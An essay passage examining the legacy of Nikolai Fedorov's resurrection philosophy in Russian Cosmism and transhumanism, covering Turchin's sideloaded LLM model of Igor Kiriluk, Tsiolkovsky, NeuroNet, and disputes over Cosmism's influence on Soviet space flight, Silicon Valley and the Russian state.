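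Turchin's change removes Fedorov's hardest practical problem, finding a peasant's particles in the soil, but it creates another. Almost nothing survives about most people who have ever lived, so the AI would have to invent most of each life. The result might be a peasant who could have existed rather than the one who did, whereas Fedorov's particles had at least belonged to a particular dead man. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov concede part of this. They separate the similarity between two minds, which people could in principle measure, from whether a copy of someone really is that person, which they leave to future science or AI. They also think cryonics has the best chance of working because it rests on the fewest assumptions.

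Turchin is closest to Fedorov when he explains why anyone should resurrect the dead when an AI could create new and happier people instead. He answers that people have obligations to their parents, children and spouses. If one woman is resurrected, she may want her parents back. They will want theirs, and so on until everybody has returned. The chain continues as long as there is enough affection in each family, and because it runs through children and spouses as well as parents, it reaches people who left no descendants. This is a weaker claim than that of Fedorov, who thought the living owed it to the dead to resurrect them whether or not anyone missed them. Turchin also gives the work to a machine, while Fedorov thought that doing it together would make people brothers.

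In the meantime, Turchin builds models of individuals by giving a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a very long file about each person's life. He calls this sideloading. *Sideloading* (2024) describes it as the only immortality technology that "actually works", though his project page calls it a first step.

Early in 2026 he made a model of Igor Kiriluk, a transhumanist who had died in 2022 and whose brain is at KrioRus. He writes in *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* that he had about 4,000 pages to work from, including Kiriluk's private messages and scientific articles. Kiriluk had kept no diary, and much of his correspondence was included only as AI-generated summaries, so an AI was now selecting what to keep. The model is placed in a virtual garden with a ginger cat, which Kiriluk's mother requested. It often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished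 doctorate.

Some people disliked the project because of their views on consciousness or their Christianity. Turchin himself agreed with a critic that the model's reports of feelings are no evidence that it has them. Pride, by contrast, calls the model "a full-fledged personality" and says such copies are a splendid first stage of the resurrection Fedorov wanted.

Kiriluk's mother writes to the model regularly and treats it as her son, so here a parent is trying to bring back her child, the reverse of what Fedorov had in mind. Turchin says that parents generally oppose such experiments and that she was the first to agree.

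### Tsiolkovsky's radiant humanity and the NeuroNet

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) imagined a future in which there might be no separate people left to save, whereas cryonicists and makers of digital copies want to save particular people. A self-taught scientist, he read at Fedorov's library, and his calculations for liquid-fuelled rockets later made him a Soviet hero. He wanted humans to settle the universe before the earth became uninhabitable, but he saw space travel as only a step towards a more perfect humanity. He believed that human bodies would eventually turn into radiation and everyone would merge "into the radiant state of a higher order". Bernstein traces his religious ideas to theosophy, an esoteric movement that drew on Asian religions, rather than to Christianity.

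Some of the transhumanists Bernstein met want to become rays of light and travel through the universe. That wish preserves the radiation but need not include the merging, since a ray might still travel alone. Pavel Luksha, who teaches at the Skolkovo management school near Moscow, has done the opposite. He keeps the merging and replaces the radiation with electronics. He and the entrepreneur Timur Shchukin founded the Russian NeuroNet group, which hopes to link human brains directly through neural interfaces. (Shchukin had earlier worked with Dmitry Itskov, whose Avatar Project aims to move digitised minds into artificial carriers.)

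Shchukin wants to link brains because he thinks people communicate badly and therefore fail to solve problems together. Luksha, inspired by Tsiolkovsky's radiant state, told Bernstein that a "true collective consciousness" would emerge, in which people would no longer know whose thought or emotion they were having and would feel like one body. He also thinks humanity has little to lose, because it will either reach this state or die out.

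Better communication does not require what Luksha describes, since two people can understand each other perfectly without ceasing to be separate people. The group admits that even the modest version has dangers, because nobody could hide a tactless thought, children might never learn to read or speak, and hackers could steal the contents of a brain. Bernstein worries most about mind control, because the Russian government has funded NeuroNet and jailed citizens for what they wrote on Facebook.

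Other transhumanists reject the merged mind because they want to live forever as themselves. If a woman's mind dissolves into a million others, humanity may survive, but she may be as gone as if she had died. Luksha and Shchukin can accept this because they care about the survival of the species and are not, strictly speaking, immortalists.

Bernstein finds this rejection of merging "very Christian", although it comes from atheists. Christians expect each person to be resurrected as the same unique individual, and she thinks the transhumanists kept this idea of the person when they gave up God. Her fieldwork gives her some support, since Luksha and Shchukin, who accept merging, take inspiration from Buddhism, Hinduism and the mystic George Gurdjieff. But two men are a small sample. "Christian" also describes what these atheists want better than it explains why they want it, because a person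 with no religious background could dread losing herself in a hive for the same reason she dreads death.

### Batin's turn to cooperation

Transhumanists can refuse to merge their minds and still want people to work together, and some began to say so while Bernstein was finishing her book. Mikhail Batin, a businessman who founded a charity for research on longer life, had once argued with her that the social sciences and humanities were superfluous and that immortality needed only biology. She told Kuchinov that about four years later Batin "suddenly began speaking a Fedorovian language" and defined transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation.

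From 2017 Bernstein saw Russian transhumanists argue loudly on Facebook that capitalism could not deliver immortality. Turchin wrote that drug companies competing to sell it would achieve nothing, and the transhumanists complained that such a contest would come down to winning grants and laundering money. Their model of cooperation was the AIDS patients of the 1980s, who lobbied governments, held huge demonstrations and forced the development of new drugs. The transhumanists say that everyone is terminally ill with ageing and so belongs to the same group of patients. Fedorov's followers Gorsky and Setnitsky had made much the same appeal in the early Soviet period, with the slogan "Mortals of all countries, unite!"

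Batin's new definition keeps Fedorov's belief that people must unite against death. As Bernstein reports it, the definition does not mention the dead, who for Fedorov were the whole reason to unite. Batin also had a practical reason to value cooperation, regardless of what he had read. The transhumanists wanted to bring thousands of people into the streets, as AIDS activists had, but could not.

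## Where accounts of Fedorov's influence disagree

Batin may sound like Fedorov, but that does not show where Batin got his ideas. Some scholars see a tradition that runs from Fedorov to the people Bernstein studied. Others think later admirers assembled it from writers who had little to do with one another.

### Disciples, poets and Lenin's body

Fedorov had followers in the early Soviet Union. Alexander Gorsky, a poet and musicologist, published a book about him in the late 1920s, and the economist Nikolai Setnitsky reprinted the first volume of his writings at his own expense. Few people are likely to have read either. The original edition of that volume had only 480 copies, which the disciples gave away, and Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, describes Gorsky's circle as small and not very successful at spreading Fedorov's ideas. The writer Maxim Gorky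 did more to make Fedorov known by quoting him to Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of the Soviet state. But the line he quoted was about mastering nature, and Gorky avoided endorsing the idea that anyone could become immortal.

The Biocosmists, anarchists and poets who came together around 1920, are a harder case. Young (2012) places them among Fedorov's "Twentieth-Century Followers" in *The Russian Cosmists*, in the same chapter as Gorsky and Setnitsky. New Lines Magazine quotes their 1921 manifesto, which called death "logically absurd, ethically impermissible and aesthetically ugly". They demanded the right to live forever and to travel freely between planets. When Lenin died in 1924, they announced a programme to resurrect him.

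All this sounds like Fedorov, but Siddiqi reports that nobody outside Gorsky's circle who pursued immortality in the 1920s named Fedorov as a direct influence. The Biocosmists also demanded rights for the living, whereas Fedorov began with a debt to the dead. Their two short-lived journals are the obvious place to look for an acknowledgement of him.

The story linking Lenin's preservation to Fedorov depends on whether Leonid Krasin, the Bolshevik who first proposed freezing the body, followed Fedorov. Bernstein told Kuchinov that it is uncertain whether he did. If so, the mausoleum might be an early attempt at the Common Task. One piece of supposed evidence is an account by James Andrews, a biographer of Tsiolkovsky, of a circle of scientists, including Krasin, who called themselves Biocosmists and considered themselves Fedorov's disciples. Hagemeister (2012), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii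 and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, replies that this circle never existed.

That doesn't settle what Krasin himself believed, which only his papers or the records of the embalming could show. Even a proven plan to resurrect Lenin would not fit Fedorov's ideas well, since Fedorov wanted to resurrect everyone and would probably not have started with a head of government.

### What Tsiolkovsky saw in the library

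Tsiolkovsky matters most to the genealogy because he could connect Fedorov to Soviet space flight. As a teenager he lived in Moscow from 1873 to 1876 and read at the Chertkov Library, where Fedorov then worked. Later writers turned this into a friendship. New Lines Magazine calls Tsiolkovsky one of Fedorov's protégés, and according to the Theosophical Society's *Navigating Spaceship Earth*, he considered Fedorov his "university".

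Siddiqi consulted the pencilled manuscript of Tsiolkovsky's autobiography. In the version published in 1939, after his death, Tsiolkovsky says he *met* a library employee who turned out to be Fedorov. In the manuscript he says only that he *noticed* the man, and Siddiqi infers that the two never spoke. Tsiolkovsky mentions Fedorov in no other writing. An early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well heard from the family that he had learned of Fedorov's philosophy as an adult, from magazine articles. The story that Fedorov pointed Tsiolkovsky towards space probably began with a 1971 newspaper article.

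The dates are also evidence against the friendship. Tsiolkovsky published his main rocket calculations in 1903, three years before Fedorov's disciples published the first volume of his work, and in 1911 he credited Jules Verne with giving him the idea.

Tsiolkovsky could still have taken something from Fedorov later, and Siddiqi thinks he probably knew of the Common Task. But Hagemeister doubts that he was a disciple, because the two men's answers to death are incompatible. Tsiolkovsky believed that atoms are alive and indestructible, and that a person is a temporary arrangement of them. After death the atoms form other, happier beings, so in his view death is an illusion and nobody needs resurrecting. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky, an avid reader of Tsiolkovsky's pamphlets, objected, as Fedorov could have, that immortal matter would not satisfy anyone who wanted to survive as an individual.

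Little evidence also connects Tsiolkovsky's philosophy with the engineers who built the rockets. Hagemeister thinks esoteric ideas about redemption motivated Tsiolkovsky's own research, but Siddiqi found no sign that Sergei Korolev, the designer behind Sputnik, or his colleagues had read his philosophical pamphlets, though they admired his mathematics. The hundreds of memoirs about the space programme that appeared in the 1990s contain no hint of a mystical motive, although their writers were free to criticise the Soviet state and often did.

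### A tradition named in 1970

Neither Fedorov nor Tsiolkovsky used the term "Russian Cosmism". Hagemeister and Siddiqi both trace it to about 1970, when it appeared in an encyclopedia article on the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. Semenova and a few other philosophers adopted it later that decade for Fedorov's ideas, and by the 1990s a large literature presented Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky, Vernadsky and others as a single movement. Hagemeister calls this a typical "invention of a tradition". Vernadsky, for example, shared Fedorov's wish to master nature but, in Siddiqi's judgement, had probably never heard of him.

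Nikolai Gavriushin, one of the first scholars to use the label "Russian Cosmism," published a paper called "From the History of Russian Cosmism" in 1972. But by 1993 he was asking whether there had ever been such a thing, and he called it a "Trojan horse" that hid theosophists, occultists and Christian heretics.

Aleksandrov, in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, accuses Hagemeister of politicising the Cosmists, who had no common programme and often held opposite political views. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats them all as nationalists, but it also supports Hagemeister, because thinkers who disagreed so sharply are harder to regard as a school.

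People can belong to a tradition before anyone names it, so a late label does not rule out earlier influence. Someone can also be Fedorov's heir without an unbroken chain of followers linking the two. Semenova came to Fedorov nearly seventy years after his death, and anyone who reads her edition can do the same. Hagemeister's argument therefore weakens the case for an early twentieth-century movement much more than it weakens a living reader's claim to have learned from Fedorov.

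### From Moscow to California

The boldest accounts extend Fedorov's influence to California. A subtitle in New Lines Magazine says his theories "spurred the space race and Silicon Valley's quest to end aging". The blurb on The Portobello Bookshop's page for *Lenin Walked on the Moon*, a history of Cosmism by the French philosopher Michel Eltchaninoff, calls the movement "a principal source of inspiration for Californian transhumanists".

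The evidence in Eltchaninoff's book is thinner than that. *Michel Eltchaninoff* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) lists the links the book offers. Robert Ettinger, the father of cryonics, had Russian origins, and Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, was born in Russia. American and Russian followers of the New Age met through the Esalen Institute in California. Elon Musk has quoted Tsiolkovsky, and the transhumanists Max More and Ray Kurzweil refer to Cosmism in their work. Giulio Prisco, who founded Turing Church, acknowledges the Cosmists' influence.

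Prisco's acknowledgement is good evidence of what influenced him. The other evidence is weak, because people do not acquire a philosophy from their birthplace, and Musk could quote a rocket pioneer without sharing Fedorov's aim of resurrecting the dead. Coeckelbergh thinks the parallels deserve study but calls this part of the book underdeveloped. Nigel Li is harsher in Georgetown University's *The pseudo-metaphysics of Russian Cosmism* (2023), where he complains of "wild conjectures", such as Eltchaninoff wondering whether Musk met any Cosmists when he visited Russia.

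In *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, Genovese writes that Fedorov's ideas "motivate much of our techno-capitalist present" but says he is not claiming a direct connection between Fedorov and American capitalists. Even an indirect connection would require people who passed the ideas on. Genovese mentions the exchanges at Esalen, but for the entrepreneurs themselves he relies mostly on resemblances, such as their wish to leave the earth and to move minds into machines.

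In *Russian Cosmism*, a review of an anthology edited by the art theorist Boris Groys, Dillon says the book neglects the most obvious question, which is how these ideas travelled from Moscow to Silicon Valley. They may hardly have travelled until recently. e-flux's *No Man's Space* describes Cosmism as a niche topic until the end of the 2000s, around the time transhumanists such as Ben Goertzel became interested. Americans had been practising cryonics for about forty years by then.

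Influence is easier to show when someone has recorded it. Bernstein told Kuchinov that the artist Anton Vidokle, who has made three films about Cosmism, first learned of it from Groys and then read about it in depth. Showing that Fedorov influenced Silicon Valley would require similar accounts from its founders, with dates showing that they learned of his ideas early enough to affect their plans.

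### Whether Russians are more collective

Bernstein thinks Russian immortalists are unusually collective, at least compared with American cryonicists. They could be so whether or not they learned it from Fedorov. Russians say that freezing should be a state programme, she told Kuchinov, but "no one in America says that." However, her comparison started from a single article, the only work on cryonics she had come across at the time.

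Sophie Pinkham, who reviewed the book for The Nation, calls this part of Bernstein's argument "somewhat shaky". She points out that Americans have also concentrated on preserving relatives, especially parents, and that everyone who agrees to be frozen must trust future generations. Pinkham is right that this trust cannot be distinctively Russian, because all frozen people depend on others to keep them frozen. Her point about parents is a stronger objection, because Bernstein connects caring for parents with Fedorov. Pinkham does allow that KrioRus's dealings with the Fedorovians give Russian cryonics a "special flavor".

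*Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, a review in Public Books, is more favourable to Bernstein. It compares her book with Abou Farman's *On Not Dying* (2020), a study of American transhumanists. The reviewer finds that libertarian individualism is common among Farman's subjects and open collectivism among Bernstein's, and accepts her argument that Russian transhumanism is home-grown. Farman's fieldwork is a better basis for comparison than one article, although he and Bernstein asked different questions.

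The same review is less convincing about Fedorov's influence. It finds "Fedorovian leitmotifs" in every project Bernstein describes, including research to stop ageing, which Americans pursue without drawing on Fedorov. It also notes that many of these Russians want a specifically Russian project that would restore the prestige of the Sputnik era. That wish would give them a reason to claim Fedorov as a predecessor even if they had taken their ideas from American websites.

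Bernstein's most vivid example of collectivism is the Bolshevik Alexander Bogdanov. In his novel *Red Star* (1908), a Russian revolutionary visits a communist Mars, where people regularly exchange blood to live longer and share their health equally. Bogdanov called this "physiological collectivism". He tried it himself in the 1920s and died after an exchange with a student who had tuberculosis. Pinkham contrasts him with Ambrosia, a Californian company that, according to Genovese, charged $8,000 to $12,000 for infusions of young blood.

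This contrast is between a Bolshevik of the 1920s and a recent start-up, so it may reflect the difference between communism and capitalism more than that between Russia and America. It would be fairer to compare an American company with KrioRus, which also charges its customers.

"Collective" can also mean that the individual gives way to the whole. P2P Foundation's *Russian Cosmism* cites Young's view that nearly all the Cosmists would have put the whole first if the two conflicted. Most of the transhumanists Bernstein describes would not do so, since they firmly refuse to merge their minds. Fedorov wanted people to work "with everyone and for everyone", but he took the Trinity as his model because its three persons remain distinct.

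The Russian transhumanists began attacking capitalism only in 2017, after Bernstein's fieldwork had ended, which makes it harder to argue that they inherited their collectivism from Fedorov. If his legacy had shaped their politics all along, she would probably have heard such attacks sooner. They may instead have grown tired of waiting for companies to fund research. There are also left-wing transhumanists in America, who call themselves technoprogressives because the word "transhumanist" has become so closely tied to libertarianism, and the French transhumanist association is called Technoprog.

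Bernstein is more cautious than some of her readers. She complained to Kuchinov that reviewers passed off their own opinions as her arguments. Two attributed the Russian interest in immortality to falling birth rates and high mortality, another to the "hard" life in Russia, and others cited totalitarianism or the environmental crisis. One wrote that Russian immortalism was more "spiritual" and "collectivist" than Silicon Valley's. Bernstein said she had discussed this difference without such labels, and denied trying to make Russia exotic. But she also says that cryonics is "culturally conditioned in different ways everywhere", which makes it understandable that reviewers looked for a national explanation.

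Anthropologists could make progress by asking Russian and American cryonics customers the same questions, such as whom they froze first and who should pay. A special issue of *Social Analysis* on kinship and technological immortality, which Bernstein edited with Annelin Eriksen and listed as forthcoming in April 2026, may include some of these comparisons.

### The autocrat and the unfit

Fedorov's heirs keep his hope of resurrecting everyone but say much less about his politics. New Lines Magazine quotes him as writing, "Autocracy is the common task." He thought a constitution kept people immature by making amusement and play the goal of life. He wanted an Orthodox autocrat to preside over humanity as one patriarchal family.

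Bernstein told Kuchinov that Fedorov combined ultra-reactionary with ultra-progressive ideas. She said that transhumanists and left-wing artists, like the Fedorovians, play down the reactionary ones, and added that "even I, in fact, minimize it". Readers who know Fedorov mainly through her work or Gacheva's museum are therefore likely to think him less reactionary than he was.

This matters because Fedorov needed the autocrat. The Common Task requires everyone to take part, which Siddiqi notes can be interpreted as totalitarian, because nobody would be free to decline. An autocrat can force unwilling people to join, but Gacheva, who prefers something like Christian socialism, and Batin, who speaks of cooperation, would have to persuade them. If some still refused, the project could be universal only with the compulsion that Gacheva and Batin have left out.

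Tsiolkovsky's admirers have even more to leave out. He wanted a perfected humanity to fill the universe, and he argued for eliminating most other living things, including people he considered defective, so that no atom would suffer as part of them. In a text he finished in 1918, he called for the extinction of what he termed the lowest races. Luksha takes inspiration from the radiant state but leaves out these eliminations and the fact that only the descendants of the chosen would become radiant. Fedorov wanted to resurrect the people Tsiolkovsky wanted to eliminate, which is another reason to doubt that Tsiolkovsky was his disciple.

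### Cosmism and the Russian state

Cosmism has attracted nationalists. Siddiqi quotes a Cosmist who argued in 1998 that a Russian tradition with Tsiolkovsky at its centre could become the basis for "national revival". Some writers think that Cosmism now shapes Russian state ideology, but its appeal to nationalists does not show that the government has adopted it.

Genovese traces a more specific line of influence, through the far-right philosopher Alexander Dugin. The historian Lev Gumilyov borrowed from Vernadsky and from Alexander Chizhevsky, who studied the sun's effects on human behaviour, and concluded that cosmic radiation gives the leaders of certain peoples a drive to conquer. Dugin built on Gumilyov, and Genovese says both men turned universal ideas to nationalist ends.

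This line of influence does not go back to Fedorov if Vernadsky had never heard of him. Dugin is also an odd heir to Cosmism, because he denounced it in a 1992 article, cited by Hagemeister, as the "occult shadow ideology" of Soviet Marxism. Dugin may still have absorbed some of its ideas from Gumilyov, but historians would have to show which ones, and that officials took them from Dugin.

Li faults Eltchaninoff for conjecture but makes a large conjecture himself in the Georgetown University review. He compares Fedorov's union of sons and fathers with a 2023 ceremony in St Petersburg at which Putin presided over the raising of the imperial, Soviet and Russian flags. He concedes that Eltchaninoff does not draw this connection, yet calls Cosmism and its influence on the "Russian Idea" the metaphysical justification for the war with Ukraine. The ceremony need not reflect Fedorov's influence,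 since governments everywhere honour their ancestors and Fedorov thought that commemorating the dead was no substitute for resurrecting them.

In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing caught Putin telling Xi Jinping that repeated organ transplants might let people grow younger and even become immortal. New Lines Magazine opens its essay on Fedorov with this remark but gives no evidence that Putin had Fedorov in mind. Putin was talking about keeping the living alive, which people wanted long before Fedorov, and he did not mention the dead in the reported exchange. The magazine also reports that Putin has directed millions of dollars to longevity research by his eldest daughter, Maria Vorontsova. This is evidence of official interest in longer life, but showing Fedorov's influence would require other evidence, such as a speech, a funding decision or an official's account of what he had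 read.
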